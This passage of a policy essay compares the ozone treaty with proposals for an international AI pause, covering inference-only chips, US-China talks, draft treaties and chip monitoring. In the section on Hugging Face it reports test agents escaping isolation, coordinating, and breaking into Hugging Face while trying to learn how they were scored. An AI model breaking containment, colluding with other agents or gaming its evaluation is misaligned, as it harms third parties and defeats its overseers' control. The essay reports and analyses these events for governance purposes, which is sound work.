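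This is possible because training requires operations that inference does not, and a chip's designers can restrict those operations. In the most extreme design, the manufacturer permanently etches one approved model's weights into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas, which contains a small Meta model with eight billion weights. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as one of Nvidia's chips, but nobody has published an independent test.

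The larger chip makers have not gone nearly so far. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia and AMD now divide inference between two kinds of hardware. General-purpose graphics chips process the user's prompt, and specialised chips generate the answer. The graphics chips can also train models, so the industry is building better inference systems, but these would not enforce a pause. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for enforcing rules through hardware are not yet designs engineers could build.

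Inference-only chips would also not keep AI's capabilities fixed. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model can solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each one, for example by making many attempts or reasoning for longer. A model that regulators approved as safe could become more dangerous if its owner ran it on ten times as many chips.

The proposal does resemble the switch from CFCs economically, because regulation would create the market for the replacement. Model-specific chips are unattractive today because a better model soon makes them obsolete, and Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to remove that drawback. CFC substitutes also had no buyers until governments restricted CFCs.

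But HFCs gave refrigerator makers everything they had wanted from CFCs, and left them free to build better refrigerators. Inference-only chips would let users keep the AI they already have, but developers buy training chips to build the next model, and these chips wouldn't let them do that. Existing models would also remain dangerous, since a model that can break into computer networks could still do so during a pause. In that respect the chips are closer to HCFCs, which only bought time. Nobody has an AI equivalent of HFCs, which would have to provide the benefits of more capable systems without the danger.

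### The cost, and the gain from acting alone

A pause would cost far more than giving up CFCs. The EPA's estimate of what the Montreal Protocol cost the United States is over $60 billion in today's dollars. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. That figure indicates how much investors have staked on continued growth. It doesn't measure the cost of a pause, because much of the capacity could still serve customers during one.

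How much states would give up in a pause also depends on how well they can tell training from inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if states do not trust the monitoring, they may have to switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. They would then lose the use of existing AI as well. A hardwired pause is attractive mainly because it might avoid that loss.

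The benefits are much harder to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs the world $2 trillion and that the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $500 trillion. The pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. Informed people's estimates of the risk differ by far more than that, so the same calculation can support either side. Carlsmith thinks the case for at least having the option to slow down is quite strong, but he also worries that an international system of restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

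The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country followed, but nothing comparable seems true of AI. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company or country that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

That is a little too strong for the country in the lead. A government can reduce accidents at its own laboratories whatever its rivals do, and a country that is a year ahead can slow down for some months without being overtaken. Holliday suggests that an American pause of this kind might interest China in joining. In the Solomon interview, Raskin proposed that China go first, by banning systems that nobody can control. But neither country could pause alone for ten years without expecting to fall behind.

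### Harm that nobody can measure in advance

Ozone scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere, ozone overhead and the rate of skin cancer. AI researchers can measure what a model can do, but they have no instrument for measuring how close the world is to losing control of one. AI also poses many different risks, such as lost jobs, cyberattacks and emotional dependence on chatbots, and an action that reduces one may not reduce another.

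Uncertainty about AI's risks is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than it first appears, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol without proof of how much ozone the world would lose. But the chemistry was mostly settled by then, and they were arguing about the size of the effect, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcome can happen at all.

Another of Solomon's tests is how hard a mistake would be to undo. She thought lasting damage, such as that from CFCs, deserved more caution. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. If a system ever escaped human control, that might also be impossible to reverse. Irreversibility is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, as governments did on CFCs, but it does not establish how likely the harm is.

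### The ozone hole and the attack on Hugging Face

The event most like the discovery of the ozone hole came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

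Like the ozone hole, the attack was a real instance of a harm that had been forecast, but its cause was much easier to establish. OpenAI concluded within about ten days that its own agents were probably responsible, while scientists needed almost three years to prove that CFCs had caused the hole.

The attack had two weaknesses as a source of public pressure. It harmed a technology company, and most people have no reason to feel as threatened by that as they did by skin cancer. It also looked like a containment failure at one laboratory, which better security might fix, whereas nobody could fix the ozone hole locally. One of Solomon's hosts suggested that AI companions could make the issue personal, since many people know someone who uses them. That might well produce a public movement, but it would probably demand rules for chatbots, which would not slow the training of frontier models.

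The companies responded faster than the governments. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to "pace the frontier". The American and Chinese governments refused to slow development, according to Nautilus.

Public alarm may still grow. In November, failures in air traffic control, banking and other networks revived fears of AI-powered attacks. Holliday said investigators had attributed some recent attacks to AI and people could only wonder about others. He thought that if an attack crippled critical infrastructure, politicians might quickly consider options they now reject. There is reason for some caution about this view, since the ozone hole did little to persuade the governments that opposed controls.

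### DuPont and the AI laboratories

Like DuPont in 1986, AI laboratories have a reason to want rules that also bind their competitors, since each says it cannot safely slow down while the others continue. That makes their calls for regulation more believable, because a company that would never accept a limit alone can sincerely want one that applies to everyone.

Some observers suspect other motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June Anthropic urged laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing proves little. A company about to sell shares may benefit from describing its technology as dangerously powerful, but investors who took a pause seriously would expect slower growth. Semiconductor shares fell when Anthropic's chief executive,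 Dario Amodei, repeated the call in September, according to Oh, a former president of Seoul National University.

The larger difference is that DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, which were a small part of its business. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no safer product to replace them. The two companies could still profit from a pause, because no newcomer could train a rival model. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that existing developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. The EPA had expected CFC quotas to enrich producers in a similar way.

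Chip makers are in some ways closer to DuPont's position, because they could sell a new generation of inference-only hardware to replace the chips that a treaty retired. But they would first have to give up some of their most valuable products, and none has asked for such a treaty. For now, some companies in the AI industry say they would accept limits, but no large company's profits clearly depend on them.

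### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the Trump administration argued that slowing AI development would give China a chance to catch up. According to Oh, Beijing denounced the idea as a Cold War-style attempt to preserve American dominance. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, had seen little sign of an AI arms control agreement that June.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

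The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two countries intend to draft an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

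BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result more ambitiously, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump told the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these accounts reports a limit on training or the number of chips.

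Competition over chips intensified that week. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and China threatened countermeasures. The Shenzhen meeting produced no limits and no target date for binding controls. The Vienna Convention of 1985 also set no limits, but the delegates there did at least set such a date.

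### Shared harm and strategic advantage

No government wanted to deplete the ozone layer, and every country shared the damage. A runaway AI system would be the same kind of shared harm. But a powerful system that its owner could control would offer a military and economic advantage that each state might want for itself and fear a rival gaining.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or race to develop advanced AI. Each country that races causes the same expected harm to both. If only one races, it also gains an advantage worth 5, and its rival loses 5. The numbers are invented.

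| One country's result | If each racer causes a harm of 3 | If each racer causes a harm of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other pauses | 2 | −1 |
| It pauses, the other races | −8 | −11 |
| Both race | −6 | −12 |

When the harm is 3, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up at −6. When the harm is 6, each does better by pausing, even if the other races. For the United States, CFCs were like the second case, because the expected harm was large and the advantage from making more of them was small. The American and Chinese governments behave as if AI were like the first case. Better evidence of danger could therefore change their positions even if they trusted each other no more than they do now.

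In the first case, each country also needs to know quickly if the other is cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed pause between the two countries from 2035 to 2040. Their stock of compute would keep growing while they complied, so a secret project could reach the paused frontier in less time each year. If compute doubled annually and such a project took twelve months at the start of the pause, then after three years it would take six weeks. Inference-only chips would help, because adding more of them would not speed up training.

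The ozone treaty could tolerate slow detection. Illegal CFC-11 production went unnoticed for years but added little to the chlorine in the atmosphere. A secret AI project that went unnoticed for as long could determine who wins the competition over advanced AI.

Arms control is a closer precedent for this part of the problem. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Rivals who barely trust each other can therefore give up weapons they value if they can check that the other side is doing the same. Oh doubts that governments could monitor AI as easily as nuclear weapons, because private companies develop it and data centres are much smaller than enrichment plants. Fithian replies that the site where OpenAI trained Astra is larger than Central Park. He is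 right about today's frontier models, but Oh's objection will be stronger if training becomes efficient enough to fit into an ordinary data centre.

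## Ozone treaty provisions as models for AI agreements

Most people who draft AI agreements model them on arms control, but several of their provisions work much like the Montreal Protocol's. The most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and supervises clusters of AI chips. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits but gives other countries more say.

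### Selling chips only to members

Under both drafts, members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. The Protocol's bans on trade with non-parties worked the same way, but Scher and colleagues do not cite them. The precedents they cite include the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and recent American export controls. They do mention the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments can restrict private companies to meet a treaty, since Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry it out.

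The drafts are stricter about chipmaking machines, which even members would need special approval to buy. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a country unless it met international safeguards. A country that later complied could regain access, much as non-parties that observed the ozone limits could keep trading.

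Trager and eleven co-authors (2023) propose restricting trade in other goods too. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI met international standards. Other countries could then refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI had been used in the goods' supply chain. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* cites as models the international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

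The closest ozone precedent for restricting trade in products made with AI is the abandoned plan to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. The use of AI would be even harder for inspectors to detect. A shirt designed with a chatbot's help can be identical to one designed without it, so customs officers would have to guess or turn away nearly everything from an uncertified country.

Exclusion could also hurt people who pose no danger. The Scher draft restricts sales to outsiders of all chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in most phones and laptops. A poor country with no plans to train AI might therefore need permission to buy ordinary electronics. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries over the internet, though members could stop that too.

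Restrictions can even affect the country that imposes them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an American licence requirement that covered foreigners' use of certain AI models. The company running the models could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

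A further risk is that excluded countries build their own supply, though this is much harder with chips than it was with CFCs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and that two or three companies dominate the memory they need. But China already makes some notable AI chips. It wanted its own chip industry before the United States tightened export controls in October 2022, so the controls do not explain all of its progress. They do, however, give Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. A ban on sales to outsiders would work best with China as a member, just as the ozone bans put more pressure on the remaining countries once China and India had joined.

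### Limits first, conditions later

In Vienna in 1985, governments agreed to do research and to set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites this as a model but would set the limits first. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did, it would cap training compute immediately and leave the conditions for raising the cap until later.

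Finke looked in nine treaties, including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, for conditions that would end the treaty, and found none. The treaties mainly set out how a single country can leave.

The ozone treaty could work without an end date because nobody had much reason to return to CFCs once good substitutes existed. A permanent limit on AI could sacrifice far more, since the world would give up whatever benefits safer versions of advanced systems might bring. Compute is also only a rough measure of danger, so the cap should rise if researchers learn to control powerful systems and fall if they learn to train the same systems with less compute.

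Finke recommends an initial five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives a government that wants to resume development a reason to reject every proposal and wait. The 1987 ozone treaty had a safer default, because its final cut would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it.

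The conditions for lifting the cap would also be hard to write. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose, and companies that wanted to lift it would work hard to meet the wording of any condition, whether or not the danger had passed.

Withdrawal rules matter too. A party to the Montreal Protocol can withdraw after four years, with a year's notice, and none has. Finke suggests four months' notice for AI, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members might need to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Few governments would agree to that, but under Finke's rule a country could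 leave with all its hardware and start training within months.

### Who could change the limits

The drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not.

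These numbers would go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the ban at the same level of capability for four years, the coalition would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the level below which nobody monitors training. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research on more efficient training. The ozone treaty has no counterpart to this ban; governments wanted chemists to keep looking for better ways to do without CFCs.

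In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. This procedure resembles the Protocol's adjustments, which also bind members without new ratification, although Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure for technical changes.

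The two drafts differ sharply in which countries control decisions. In the Scher draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, each of which can veto any lasting change, and other members have no vote. In the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, the council has fifteen members and decides by a majority of those voting if they cannot reach consensus. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could change the limit even if the United States and China both objected. The Protocol avoided both extremes by requiring separate majorities of developing and other countries. An AI agreement might require separate majorities of the countries that build frontier systems and those that don't, but the first group is so small that this would come close to giving its members a veto.

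Two existing bodies could do for AI what the assessment panels do for ozone. One is the expert group, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report. The other is the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both can tell governments what researchers know, but no AI treaty sets limits that governments could reconsider in response.

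Finke discusses a council of experts that would have to approve any relaxation of the cap. Asking it for the overall chance of catastrophe would cause disputes, because one government may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Narrower questions are easier to agree on, but the answers can give false comfort. Finke describes a system whose testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make it give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

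An AI panel would also have conflicts of interest, as the ozone panels do, and they would probably be worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The people best able to judge whether a limit is still necessary would often be researchers whose own work the limit had stopped.

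### Rewards for joining

The Scher draft offers member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Its preamble follows the NPT, which promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The companion text adds voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping members use safe AI. Neither draft contains a commitment as definite as the Multilateral Fund's promise to pay all agreed incremental costs.

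Such a promise would be difficult to write for AI. The Fund could work out the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but a country that has never trained a frontier model has nothing to convert. It gives up the chance to train one later, and nobody can put an agreed price on that chance.

Sharing compute also creates a dependence that paying for equipment did not. A country that rents computing power abroad can lose it overnight, as users of the American models did, whereas a converted factory keeps working even if the donors lose interest. Donated chips can also be dangerous, because those supplied for hospitals or schools might be used to train a prohibited model. Equipment for making hydrocarbon refrigerators did not carry this risk because it cannot make CFCs.

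Buying up chips would be closer to what the Multilateral Fund did when it paid China and India to close their CFC plants. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could offer to buy chips from owners of small clusters. They put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, more than two-thirds of everything the Fund approved in its first 35 years. The draft avoids most of this expense by letting owners keep their chips and use them under supervision.

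### Looking for hidden chips

Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 production because the gas escaped into the shared atmosphere. Training an AI system releases nothing that a distant monitoring station could measure. Satellites can detect a large data centre's heat and heavy power lines, but a small data centre looks like any other building.

The substitute is to track the chips. Scher and colleagues would compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips countries declare, much as Rowland compared the CFCs companies had made with the amount in the air. But the records are already incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls work only if governments can check who uses a chip after its sale and catch shipments through third countries,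 but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

The table combines the draft's estimates of how fast a hidden cluster could reach the banned level of training with its judgment of how easily investigators could find such a cluster.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | easy to find |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
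| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | hard, especially below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | very hard |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, possibly without anyone noticing. Matching a frontier model would take far longer. By Fithian's estimate of the hardware used to train GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 similar chips would need more than 30 years to repeat the run. But if training became three times as efficient each year for four years, they would need only five to seven months. The case for monitoring chips thus depends heavily on the research ban, which is harder to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

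Inspectors would have an easier task at declared sites, where they could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so restricting a site to slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing inference. Chips that securely report their own use would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

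The Scher draft is weakest at checking suspected secret sites. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to make up for this. By contrast, NOAA could monitor ozone-depleting gases by sampling the air over Hawaii, which didn't require China's permission.

One missed violator of an AI treaty would also matter far more than the illegal CFC-11 producers did, because those producers added little to the chlorine in the atmosphere. Scher and colleagues believe that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would let members sabotage or bomb a suspected project as a last resort. The ozone treaty's harshest penalty is suspending a country's rights under the treaty. Someone who expects less extreme harm from AI could accept a milder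 treaty and a few violations. Most governments have accepted this with the NPT, even though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons.

Each of these provisions depends on an assumption that was at least roughly true of CFCs but may not be true of AI.

| Ozone provision | AI proposal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on trade with non-parties | Chip sales only to members (Scher and colleagues); import bans on uncertified countries (Trager) | Outsiders cannot make or smuggle enough chips, and customs officers can recognise restricted goods |
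| Framework first, limits later | A cap first, conditions for raising it later (Finke) | Governments that disagree about the danger now will agree within a few years on what is safe |
| Adjustments | Compute thresholds that a council can change (Scher and colleagues) | Compute remains a good guide to capability, and the leading AI powers accept the council's decisions |
| Assessment panels | A council of experts on relaxing the cap (Finke) | Experts can test for the dangers that matter and judge them independently of their employers |
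| Multilateral Fund | Access to AI infrastructure for members (Scher and colleagues) | Members trust the suppliers, and recipients cannot misuse the chips |
| Reported data and air sampling | Chip registers, inspections and intelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Investigators find a secret project before it succeeds |
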